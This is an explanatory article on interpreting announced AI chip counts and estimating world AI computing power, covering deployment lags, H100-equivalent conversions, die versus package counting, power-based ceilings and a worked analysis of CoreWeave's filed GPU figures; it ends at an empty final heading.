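# AI chip counts announced by buyers and their use in estimating the world's computing power

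## What a chip count measures

AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models. Most are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google and Amazon design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Sellers seldom publish exact unit sales, according to the published methods of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates them. Buyers often announce how many chips they hold, have ordered or plan to install, as Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Oracle and others have done. Analysts use these counts to estimate how much computing power exists for AI and which firms control it.

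A chip count announced by a buyer may refer to chips it plans to have or to chips already running. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on Instagram that the company was building infrastructure that would include "350,000 H100s by the end of this year", a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*. The H100 was then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Zuckerberg's figure was a target for the whole company's stock. In September, Elon Musk posted that his AI company, xAI, had brought its "100k H100 training cluster online" (Fortune, 2024), a claim that one set of machines in Tennessee was already running. Adding the two figures to get 450,000 H100s would mix planned chips with chips reported to be running, and the total would not apply to any particular date.

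### From order to operation

A chip is *ordered* once a contract covers it, *delivered* when the buyer receives it, *installed* when technicians have mounted it in a data center, and *operational* when it has power and cooling and can run workloads.

A chip can appear in Nvidia's revenue before the company that will run it has received anything, as Epoch AI acknowledges in the FAQ to its data on chip owners. When a cloud company orders a Blackwell GPU, from the generation that Nvidia began selling in late 2024, Nvidia often ships the finished chip to a firm that assembles servers, and books the revenue when it ships. The assembler builds the chip into a rack, most commonly the NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. The rack then travels to the data center, perhaps after some time in storage, and workers connect it to electricity, liquid cooling and the network.

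The time from delivery to operation ranges from weeks to months. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, disclosed an installation time of about three months and had cut it to "within weeks" by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Nvidia says training at xAI's site in Tennessee began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the cluster. That is very fast, but it is unclear when the last of the 100,000 chips joined the training. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many Blackwell installations for months in early 2025, after the cloud companies had received the servers. Epoch AI acknowledges that it lacks detailed evidence on these lags and assumes that a chip starts working half a quarter to two quarters after the seller records the revenue, with one quarter as the middle value.

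A lag of one quarter matters because the fleets grow so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned chips with the computing power of 1.36 million H100s at the end of 2024 and 4.98 million a year later. Steady growth at that rate is about 38 percent a quarter, so if chips start running one quarter after they are counted, about 72 percent of the counted computing power is in operation. In Epoch AI's full model, which allows for a range of lags, the operational share at the end of 2025 is 69 percent, so nearly a third of Google's computing power had been invoiced but was not yet running in a data center.

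Announcements rarely name the stage, so readers have to infer it from the verb. "Will have" refers to a future stock of chips, which may or may not be running on the target date. "Ordered" means that a contract exists. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2025 that the four largest cloud providers had ordered 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) says the same four companies had "already bought" them, and counts them as 1.8 million packages with two pieces of silicon in each. Most of those packages had almost certainly not yet arrived, although "bought" suggests that they had. Blackwell brought in about $11 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, which pays for around 300,000 packages at the $33,000 to $42,000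 per GPU that Epoch AI assumes.

"Brought online" refers to the last stage and is the strongest claim among the common phrases. "Capacity" is the least precise, since it can mean a number of chips or the megawatts a firm has contracted for, built or switched on. If the company adds a qualifier such as "active" or "operational", the meaning is clearer.

### H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of a mixed fleet is a poor measure of its computing power. Analysts convert such fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

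H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

"8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. It is easy to divide by the wrong H100 speed. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a model. The speed for ordinary ("dense") work is half that, or 1,979 trillion, according to a footnote. The datasheet also lists 1,979 trillion as the 16-bit speed with sparsity. An analyst who divides another chip's sparse figure by the H100's dense one doubles that chip's weight.

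Nvidia sells most of its first Blackwell chips as GB200s, each of which performs about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion, or about 0.66 H100e. A fleet of 100,000 H100s and 100,000 GB200s therefore comes to about 353,000 H100e. If the GB200s were replaced with Trainium2 chips, the fleet would still have 200,000 chips but only about 166,000 H100e.

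The speed ratio between two chips depends on the number format. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has roughly 3.5 times the dense 8-bit speed of a GB200 but about 1.6 times its 16-bit speed, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. One Rubin GPU is therefore nearly nine H100e by the 8-bit formula. A company that trains in 16-bit numbers would see less than half the gain over Blackwell that this figure implies.

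The formula leaves out memory. The H200, an upgrade of the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory against the older chip's 80, but Epoch AI gives both a weight of 1. The extra memory is still useful. When a model writes text, the chip has to fetch the model from memory to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), as Huang explained in the March 2025 speech transcribed in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, so memory speed can limit how fast the model writes. In the notes to a chart of the largest owners, Epoch AI calls its conversions approximate and most accurate for training, where the speed of arithmetic is usually the limit.

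H100e also leaves out networking. In an October 2025 speech, which Investing.com transcribed as *NVIDIA at GTC October*, Huang said that a Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 rack had ten times the performance of an H200 on a benchmark of running models. He credited much of the gain to linking 72 GPUs instead of the eight in older servers. This is the seller's own comparison, on a task that suits the product, but ten is far above 2.53, and H100e probably understates what such racks can do when they serve models to users.

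A firm that announces "equivalents" may have used a different conversion. Meta (2024) wrote that its whole portfolio would match nearly 600,000 H100s, without saying how it converted the other chips. Reuters (2024) had already reported the figure as "about 600,000 total GPUs", which is a different quantity. If Meta's other chips were slower than the H100, matching 600,000 H100s would take more than 600,000 chips.

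### Dies and packages

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the finished component that goes into a server, and it contains one or more dies and their memory. An H100 has one processor die, so counting dies gives the same number as counting packages. A Blackwell package has two, and Nvidia has changed whether it uses "GPU" to mean the die or the package.

In the March 2025 keynote, Huang said that it "was wrong" to call the two-die Blackwell chip one GPU. According to Rev's transcript, he said that each die would count as a GPU from then on, but that he would not go back and rename the Blackwell products. His sales figures nevertheless used the new unit for Blackwell. Futuriom reported that he compared the 1.3 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100's) that the four largest cloud companies bought in 2024 with 3.6 million Blackwell dies. That is nearly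 three times as many dies, but 38 percent more packages, since each Blackwell package holds two dies. Reuters described the 3.6 million simply as graphics processors. Analysts at SemiAnalysis called the new rule an example of "Jensen math" and predicted that it would need constant clarification. Nvidia planned to call its Rubin rack NVL144, for example, although it would have the same 72 packages as before.

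Confusing dies with packages can double an estimate of computing power, as Huang's October speech shows. He said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells and expected a total of 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs through 2026, compared with 4 million Hoppers outside China over that generation's life. Epoch AI reads the 6 million as dies, which makes 3 million packages, and Nvidia's accounts support this reading. Six million packages at $33,000 each would have cost almost $200 billion, but Nvidia's revenue from all AI computing hardware was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, and Blackwell sales before that were small. Epoch AI's own model, based on revenue and prices, gives 2.54 million packages, about 15 percent below the 3 million implied by Huang's figure, and the group leaves the difference unresolved. That difference is small compared with the error of counting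 dies as packages. At the GB200's weight, 3 million packages are about 7.6 million H100e, and 6 million would be 15.2 million.

In January 2026 Nvidia dropped the NVL144 name and went back to NVL72. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, described this as staying consistent with Blackwell. Nvidia's totals from the months between the two decisions, and any counts that buyers or journalists copied from them, need the most care. "GB200" can also mean the "superchip" that joins two Blackwell packages to one general-purpose processor, so the number of packages is twice the number of superchips. The 2.53 H100e above is for one package.

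### IT power and facility power

Some firms announce megawatts of power instead of chip counts, and the figure can mean either IT power or facility power. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment (chips, servers, network and storage). Facility power is the peak draw of the whole data center, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI uses a PUE range of 1.1 to 1.7.

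To convert megawatts into chips, an analyst has to know whether the company meant IT power or facility power. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so 100 megawatts of IT power can support roughly 69,000 H100s. If the 100 megawatts are facility power, they can support between about 40,000 and 63,000, depending on the PUE. Companies do not always say which they mean. Epoch AI estimates a 90 percent chance that OpenAI's published gigawatt figures refer to IT power, partly because OpenAI would have surprisingly few chips if they referred to facility power.

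Chip ratings are a third measure of power, and they give a much lower figure. The H100 is rated at a maximum of 700 watts for the chip alone, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice the combined rating of its chips.

### Owners and users

The company that announces a chip may not own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI keeps one dataset that assigns a rented chip to the cloud company and another that assigns it to the AI developer that uses it. Both methods are reasonable, but adding a cloud company's announced chips to its customer's would count many of them twice. Microsoft also gets some of its computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, so three firms could each include the same chip in their capacity.

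A company may own a site through a joint venture with outside investors or the data center's developer. Epoch AI informally assigns the chips at such a site to the company that controls them. It counts chips as in use by an AI developer if they are available to that developer, even when they are idle.

Google rents out some of its chips and uses others for search, advertising and other products, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has only a share of them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned 4.98 million H100e, of which 3.42 million were operational and about 1.58 million were available to DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is the least certain, with a 90 percent range from 1.01 million to 2.55 million, because Google does not publish DeepMind's share.

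## How analysts use firms' counts to estimate the world total

An analyst who knows how many chips one firm bought, and what share of all purchases that firm made, can estimate how many chips everyone bought. The calculation also works in reverse, from a known total to one firm's count:

world total = firm's count ÷ firm's share of purchases

firm's count = world total × firm's share of purchases

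If a hypothetical company announces that it bought 300,000 AI chips in a year, and it made 10 percent of that year's purchases, then buyers worldwide bought 3 million. If its share could be anywhere from 7 to 13 percent, the total could be anywhere from 2.3 million to 4.3 million. A 5 percent error in the company's count would matter much less, changing the total to 2.85 or 3.15 million. Analysts usually know the share less well than the count, so the share causes most of the error. Small buyers' counts make poor anchors (figures used to set or check a larger total) because an error of even one percentage point in a small share can greatly change the total. If analysts put a firm's share at 2 percent and the truth is 1 percent, their total will be half what it should be.

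An analyst can also work in the other direction, multiplying a world total estimated from sellers' revenue by the company's share. If the total is 3 million and the share is 7 to 13 percent, the company should have 210,000 to 390,000 chips. The announced 300,000 falls within that range. An announcement of 500,000 would not, and the analyst would have to ask whether the total, the share or the announcement was wrong. This check is fairly imprecise. If the total could also be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, the range would widen to between 140,000 and 585,000, which includes 500,000.

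The share also has to cover the same period as the count, so analysts cannot divide a firm's stock of chips, built up over several years, by its share of one year's purchases. Revenue shares depend on which revenue is counted. Analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, or about 21 percent of its data center revenue, which excludes gaming chips. Epoch AI explains that the customer shares in Nvidia's regulatory filings are less useful, because the customers are anonymous and many are server makers that pass the chips on.

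### Epoch AI's order of evidence

The method that Epoch AI published in April 2026 starts with a total and divides it among firms. The total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which relies mainly on sellers' revenue divided by estimated prices, checked against the few unit figures that sellers disclose. Most of its 90 percent ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium, where large data centers set a firm minimum but the central estimate rests on indirect evidence. The total includes chips that owners have since retired but excludes Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

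Nvidia's comments on its earnings then limit how much of the total the largest buyers can have taken. Several times since 2024, the company has attributed about half of its data center revenue to its top four or five customers. It has not always meant the same group:

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's term | Share of data center revenue | Firms it probably meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | Roughly 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
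| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | The same four |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% | The same four |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | The same four |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% | The same four and Meta |

The last two rows both put the big buyers' share at about half, but the second includes Meta and the first does not, so the share fell between them. If four firms made up half of the revenue in mid-2025, adding Meta would have brought the share to about 60 percent. By January 2026 all five together made up only slightly more than half, and Epoch AI uses 53 percent for that quarter. Epoch AI also has to assume that Nvidia's figure includes chips sold through server makers. This is likely, because so much of Nvidia's hardware passes through these firms that direct sales to the hyperscalers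 could hardly reach half.

Epoch AI divides this half among the hyperscalers using published estimates for each buyer, chiefly from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. For 2024, these estimates average 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for Microsoft, 11 percent for Meta, and 8 percent each for Amazon and Google. Newer estimates were scarce for 2025, so the group used capital spending, which companies report every quarter. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seems unlikely, because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers, so the group raised its share to about 13 percent.

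Analysts have studied Oracle less, and estimates of its share rely more on capital spending. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's $72 billion for the calendar year. That ratio alone would imply a 6 percent share. However, Oracle leases its buildings and told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending went on equipment, so Epoch AI uses 7 to 8 percent. Capital spending is a poorer guide to Amazon's and Google's shares, because both companies buy large numbers of chips of their own design and Amazon also builds warehouses. Epoch AI puts each company's share at about 9 percent for 2025 and considers shares as low as 5 percent or as high as 15 percent unlikely.

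The largest buyers pay less per chip, so their share of chips is slightly larger than their share of revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, they get 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than average.

Analysts make almost no use of buyers' announcements in these steps. Meta's plan for 2024 is one of the few chip counts that a hyperscaler has disclosed, and Epoch AI uses it only as a rough check on Meta's share because Meta did not confirm that it met the target.

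For some smaller owners, there is better evidence than a share of Nvidia's revenue. xAI keeps nearly all its chips at two sites near Memphis, so Epoch AI adds up what those sites can run. It estimates that xAI had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, around 3 percent of the computing power that Nvidia had sold since 2022. This figure depends mostly on when buildings came online, whereas the hyperscalers' figures include chips still in transit or storage, so a direct comparison makes xAI look somewhat smaller than it was.

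CoreWeave's regulatory filings give chip counts and power capacity, so Epoch AI does not need to estimate the company's fleet from a share. The 90 percent range for that fleet at the end of 2025 is narrow, at 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. The range for Meta's Nvidia chips at the same date, which Epoch AI has to derive from a share, is 1.42 million to 2.37 million H100e.

Tesla is the one company whose own figure Epoch AI simply accepts. In a 2025 investor presentation, Tesla stated that it had 120,000 H100e of AI training capacity at the end of September, without explaining how it had converted its chips. The figure covers only training, but it probably leaves out little data center hardware, because Tesla's cars do most of their AI processing on board. An error in the conversion would matter little, since the figure is less than 1 percent of the computing power sold worldwide by that date. It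 would change how the world total is divided between Tesla and the unnamed owners, but not the total itself, which is estimated from revenue.

Those unnamed owners hold roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power. Many are "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Projects that national governments promote made up 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and many of the firms involved are probably neoclouds too. Smuggled chips also complicate the count because nobody announces them. Epoch AI estimates that mainland China received between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e in breach of US export controls in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips through official channels since 2022.

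Custom chips are simpler, at least through 2025. The group assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. This rule stopped working for TPUs in 2026, when Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, began selling them to Anthropic as well.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

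The estimated ranges for two firms' chip counts may overlap even though one firm almost certainly has more Nvidia chips than the other. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that much of each range comes from uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If the estimate of that total is too high, the estimates for both firms are too high.

### From chips sold to chips running

Estimates of the world total based on revenue count chips sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts that total at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from early 2026, gives "more than 15 million", which probably reflects an earlier cutoff more than a revision of the estimate.) If chips take one quarter to deploy, only those sold by the end of September were running at the end of December, or about 16 million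 H100e. If they take two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million.

Three months of extra lag thus lowers the estimate by 4 million H100e, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had at the time. Epoch AI puts the three firms' combined share of the computing power in operation at around 20 to 30 percent, depending on the lag.

Assuming the same lag for every chip is a simplification that can make the estimate of chips in operation too low. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest are put to use almost immediately. Suppose the stock of chips sold triples each year, roughly as it did in 2025. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would put only a third of the stock in operation. The true figure would be 56 percent, because the third of chips put to use immediately would all be running, along with a third of the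 others.

A large and lasting backlog of uninstalled chips should eventually reduce sales, because buyers would stop ordering chips they could not install. Nvidia's continued growth is therefore some evidence against such a backlog. The group accepts, though, that buyers may stockpile for a time to secure their supply. Strong sales today are better evidence about whether last year's chips were installed than about whether this quarter's were.

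The correction also differs by firm. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI uses a higher operational share for Meta (74 percent) than for Google (69 percent) because Meta's fleet had been growing more slowly.

Jason Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's AI computing power rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Since about 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025, this implies roughly 31 million a year later. Quarterly sales give almost the same figure. Josh You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that these sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. About 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025, and if sales kept growing at that rate, they would add about 11 million in the first half of 2026.

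If sales kept to this pace in the third quarter, sellers had delivered around 39 million H100e by the end of September 2026. Assuming chips start running one quarter after delivery, about the same amount should be running at the end of December. Both figures are extrapolations, and Nvidia's move to a new generation of chips could make them wrong. Epoch AI notes that the company had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs, however, doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

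### Two estimates from 2024

Analysts made similar estimates in 2024 with much less evidence, and those estimates can be tested against later figures. The later figures are also estimates and use some of the same revenue data, so agreement between the two supports the 2024 estimates but doesn't prove them.

Epoch AI's first estimate of chip ownership covered early 2022 to July 2024. Epoch started with Nvidia's data center revenue of $111 billion, subtracted 15 to 20 percent for networking equipment, and used chip prices to convert the rest to roughly 3 million H100e. It then estimated each large buyer's share of that total as a range. The largest buyer had the widest range, 12 to 25 percent, or 360,000 to 750,000 H100e. The ranges for the other three buyers fell between 150,000 and 450,000 H100e.

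Later data support this estimate, and the comparison doesn't require any buyer to announce its chip count. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures from January 2026 add up to about 2.9 million H100e for the same months. Applying the group's newer shares to those sales, excluding the chips that Nvidia designed for China, gives Microsoft a little under 600,000 H100e, Meta about 300,000, and Amazon and Google a little over 200,000 each, all within the original ranges. For Google's TPUs, the first estimate relied partly on a SemiAnalysis report that implied about 650,000 H100e in September 2024, and the later sales figures reach almost exactly that number by the end of the month. The close match is partly luck, because the newer data leave out TPUs from before late 2022.

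Announcements mattered more in a tally of the largest owners that circulated online in late 2024. Its author estimated what each would have at the end of that year:

| Firm | Tally, end of 2024 (H100e) | Later estimate for the same date (H100e) | Announced count behind the tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 million to 1.5 million | 1.36 million owned | None |
| Microsoft | 750,000 to 900,000 | About 1.15 million from Nvidia | Meta's target, scaled up |
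| Meta | About 600,000 | 829,000 owned, including 603,000 from Nvidia | Meta's target |
| xAI | 100,000 in its known cluster | 167,000 running at its own site; 203,000 with other sites and rented chips | xAI's cluster |

The later estimates for Google, Meta and xAI come from Epoch AI. The Microsoft estimate is a rough one, made by multiplying Meta's count of Nvidia chips by the ratio of the two firms' 2024 revenue shares (21 percent for Microsoft and 11 percent for Meta).

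For Meta, the tally used the company's own target of 600,000 H100 equivalents. That figure was almost exactly right for Meta's Nvidia chips but about 230,000 too low for its whole fleet, because Meta had also bought many AMD chips. The target covered AMD chips too, so Meta either exceeded it or converted its chips to H100 equivalents differently.

The larger mistake came from estimating Microsoft's computing power from Meta's. The author assumed that Microsoft had 25 to 50 percent more than Meta. Judging by the later shares, Microsoft had bought about 90 percent more from Nvidia than Meta had. Meta's count was good enough for this purpose, but the assumed ratio between the two buyers was wrong, as in the invented example.

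xAI's announcement that it had 100,000 H100s running was sound in September 2024 but already out of date by December, when much of a second batch of the same size had come online. The tally did better with Google, which had given it no count to work from. The author inferred from capital spending that Google spent about twice as much on TPUs as on Nvidia chips, and assumed equal performance per dollar. Epoch AI's later figures, 916,000 H100e of TPUs and 433,000 of Nvidia chips, have nearly the same ratio.

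Estimates of chip sales based on revenue can easily be wrong. The tally's world figures put Nvidia's 2024 sales at about 4 million H100e, but the later quarterly figures add up to about 3.3 million. Most of the gap probably comes from networking equipment, which the author did not subtract from the revenue. Subtracting the 15 to 20 percent that Epoch AI had used would have left 3.2 to 3.4 million.

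Plans for the following year were the least reliable evidence. Musk had spoken of 300,000 Blackwell chips running at xAI by the summer of 2025. The tally's author allowed for some exaggeration and expected 200,000 to 400,000 by the end of the year. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 140,000 were running by then.

### Adding up known clusters

Analysts can also add up the clusters (large groups of linked chips) they can identify, without using shares. Konstantin Pilz and other researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI did this for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Their dataset separates existing clusters from planned ones and rates how certain the evidence for each is, from confirmed to unlikely. A cluster that a company has only announced can therefore appear in the dataset without counting towards existing capacity.

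The weakness of this approach is that it covers only a small share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that its dataset contains 10 to 20 percent of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a news brief. A separate count, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), includes 460,904 working Hopper GPUs, or about 12 percent of the 4 million that Nvidia reports having shipped outside China.

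Coverage has improved with a newer Epoch AI project that tracks individual data centers. By September 2026, it covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Calculating that percentage requires a world total, and Epoch AI's total comes from sellers' revenue, so dividing the sites' computing power by 44 percent would only reproduce that total. Site data are more useful for checking one owner at a time, as with xAI, where the analyst can see most of what the firm has.

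## CoreWeave's filed count of 250,000 GPUs

When CoreWeave went public, it told investors how many GPUs it was running and how much power supplied them. Analysts can check these figures against each other, then use them to estimate chip counts where only power is reported.

CoreWeave (2025) announced on March 3, 2025 that it had filed a Form S-1 registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The final version for share buyers, CoreWeave's *Prospectus* of March 27, contains the following figures. The last column is power divided by the number of GPUs.

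| End of year | Data centers | GPUs running | Active power | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | More than 17,000 | About 10 MW | 588 W |
| 2023 | 10 | More than 53,000 | More than 70 MW | 1,321 W |
| 2024 | 32 | More than 250,000 | More than 360 MW | 1,440 W |

CoreWeave wrote that its data centers "were running" these GPUs, so the count covers operational chips, not chips on order or in storage. It defined "data centers" as sites, or parts of sites, that were already receiving power, which excludes buildings under construction. It did not define "active power" or say whether the term includes cooling. Its definition of a GPU is broad enough to cover chips older and weaker than the H100.

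The cover of the prospectus makes clear that the SEC does not vouch for its contents. The GPU count also appears in management's discussion of the business, outside the audited financial statements. But a false count could be expensive, because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue the company over a materially false statement in the registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can be liable too, unless they show that they took reasonable care. For statements in later earnings releases and calls, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

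The filing shows how many chips CoreWeave ran, but not who used them. Microsoft probably rented many of them, since it provided 62 percent of the company's revenue in 2024.

### Watts per GPU

The chips of 2022 averaged only 588 watts each, so many of them must have been graphics cards and other low-power models. Epoch AI leaves that year out of its estimates. To find out how much power an H100 needs, it looks only at what CoreWeave added during 2024:

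GPUs added = 250,000 − 53,000 = 197,000

power added = 360 MW − 70 MW = 290 MW

power per GPU = 290 MW ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 W

This calculation assumes that CoreWeave retired none of its 2023 chips and that nearly all the new ones were H100s or H200s, both rated at 700 watts. The second assumption is reasonable, since Epoch AI estimates that 95 percent of the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2024 were Hoppers, and CoreWeave did not deploy Blackwell chips until early 2025. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave's 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* lists some GB200s in the fleet, but these may have been GH200s, Hopper chips with a similar name that CoreWeave had put into service by then.

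Server specifications give almost the same answer. A server needs 1,275 watts for each H100 it holds, and Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, for a total of 1,454 watts. The two results differ by about 1 percent, but the prospectus figures are too rounded to establish such close agreement. If CoreWeave rounded its power down to the nearest 10 MW and its 2024 count down to the nearest 10,000, the true figure could be from about 1,350 to 1,520 watts.

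The match still suggests that "active power" means IT power, the draw of the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI assumes this because companies that rent out computing usually report power that way. If the figure included cooling and other losses, and these added 30 percent, only about 1,130 watts per GPU would be left for the equipment, which is less than the server needs. An unusually efficient data center, where they added only 10 percent, is harder to rule out. The match also suggests that CoreWeave's data centers were nearly full, since empty racks would have raised the power per GPU.

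The 2023 figures also agree. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 fleet during that year, which freed about 5 MW and left 65 MW for new H100s. At 1,472 watts each, 65 MW can power about 44,200 H100s. CoreWeave reported 53,000 chips in total, and subtracting the 8,500 remaining old ones gives 44,500.

An analyst can now turn a power disclosure from any company into a ceiling on the number of chips it is running:

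maximum running chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

CoreWeave may be running far fewer chips than its power supply allows if the racks have not arrived, but it can't run many more, because every chip needs electricity. If the company's power figure turns out to be facility power, the true number of chips is lower and the upper limit still holds. An operator can exceed that limit somewhat by running each chip below its rated maximum power.

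The ceiling depends on the type of chip. For Blackwell GPUs, Epoch AI starts from the rated power of the most common servers and adds the same 14 percent:

| GPU | Rating of the chip alone | IT power per GPU | Maximum on 850 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 700 W | 1,472 W | 577,000 |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 2,080 W | 409,000 |
| B300 | 1,400 W | 2,258 W | 376,000 |

CoreWeave owned only about 4 percent of the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so its count is too small to be the basis for a world total. Its power per GPU is more widely useful, because other companies run the same servers.

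### Estimating the 2025 fleet from power alone

CoreWeave's quarterly results for 2025 gave its power but no GPU count. CoreWeave (2025) reported about 420 MW of active power at the end of March. The figure rose to 470 MW in June, 590 MW in September and 850 MW in December. The company added 490 MW during 2025, more than half of it in the last quarter.

To estimate how many GPUs those megawatts supported, Epoch AI has to guess which chips CoreWeave installed. It assumes that the company bought the same mix of H100s, H200s, B200s and B300s as Nvidia's average customer outside China. The mix has to be weighted by power, because a B200 uses more power than an H100. If half the chips added in a quarter were H100s and half were B200s, the B200s would take 59 percent of the new power.

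The mix also depends on the lag between Nvidia's sale and CoreWeave's deployment. Epoch AI uses a lag of one quarter for the first half of 2025. This fits the three-month lag CoreWeave had disclosed. It also fits the company's first offering of GB300 racks in July, a quarter after Nvidia began selling B300s. Epoch AI then shortens the lag to 0.8 quarters for July to September and 0.4 quarters, about five weeks, for the rest of the year.

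Epoch AI shortens it for two reasons. At $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU, buying a quarter's chips in advance would have tied up billions of dollars as CoreWeave grew. CoreWeave had also got faster at installing GPUs, and it quickly deployed more than 50,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs after resolving delays it had flagged in the third quarter.

The model's central estimate is that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs in 2025, with a 90 percent range of 237,000 to 258,000. That makes about 497,000 running at the end of the year, or 781,000 H100e. The average new GPU would have used about 1,980 watts, which means most were Blackwells.

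The range is narrow because it accounts only for uncertainty in Nvidia's sales, the lag and the power needs of Blackwell chips. It assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as other customers, although the company prides itself on getting new chips early. If all 490 MW had gone to B200s, CoreWeave would have added about 236,000 GPUs, slightly below the range, but they would have amounted to about 596,000 H100e instead of the model's 532,000. The model also assumes that CoreWeave installed chips as fast as it reported new power.

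Epoch AI checks the result against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumes that a Hopper GPU rents for $2 an hour and a Blackwell for $3, and that customers pay for 80 percent of the hours. The estimated fleet would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. This is a rough check. Most of CoreWeave's contracts oblige customers to pay whether or not they use the chips, and if they paid for 95 percent of the hours, the same fleet would have earned about $5.9 billion. The check is also least sensitive to the chips added in the last quarter, which most need checking. They account for only about $0.3 billion of the estimated revenue, compared with about $3.5 billion from the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had already counted.

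The other check uses a data center in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would support 734,000 H100e, 6 percent below the model's figure.

But Abilene is a Blackwell site, and about half of CoreWeave's GPUs were Hoppers. Abilene's ratio of H100e to megawatts is too high for the older half of the fleet, where it gives 311,000 H100e for 360 MW instead of about 250,000. For the 490 MW added in 2025, it gives 423,000 H100e, about a fifth less than the CoreWeave model's estimate. These errors partly cancel, so the totals look closer than they should. Abilene's ratio is equivalent to roughly 2,900 watts per Blackwell GPU, far above the 2,080 watts that the model uses for a B200. Abilene may have had power that its chips were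 not yet using. If the same was true of CoreWeave's newest data centers, the company was running fewer than 497,000 GPUs.

### Chips bought but not yet powered

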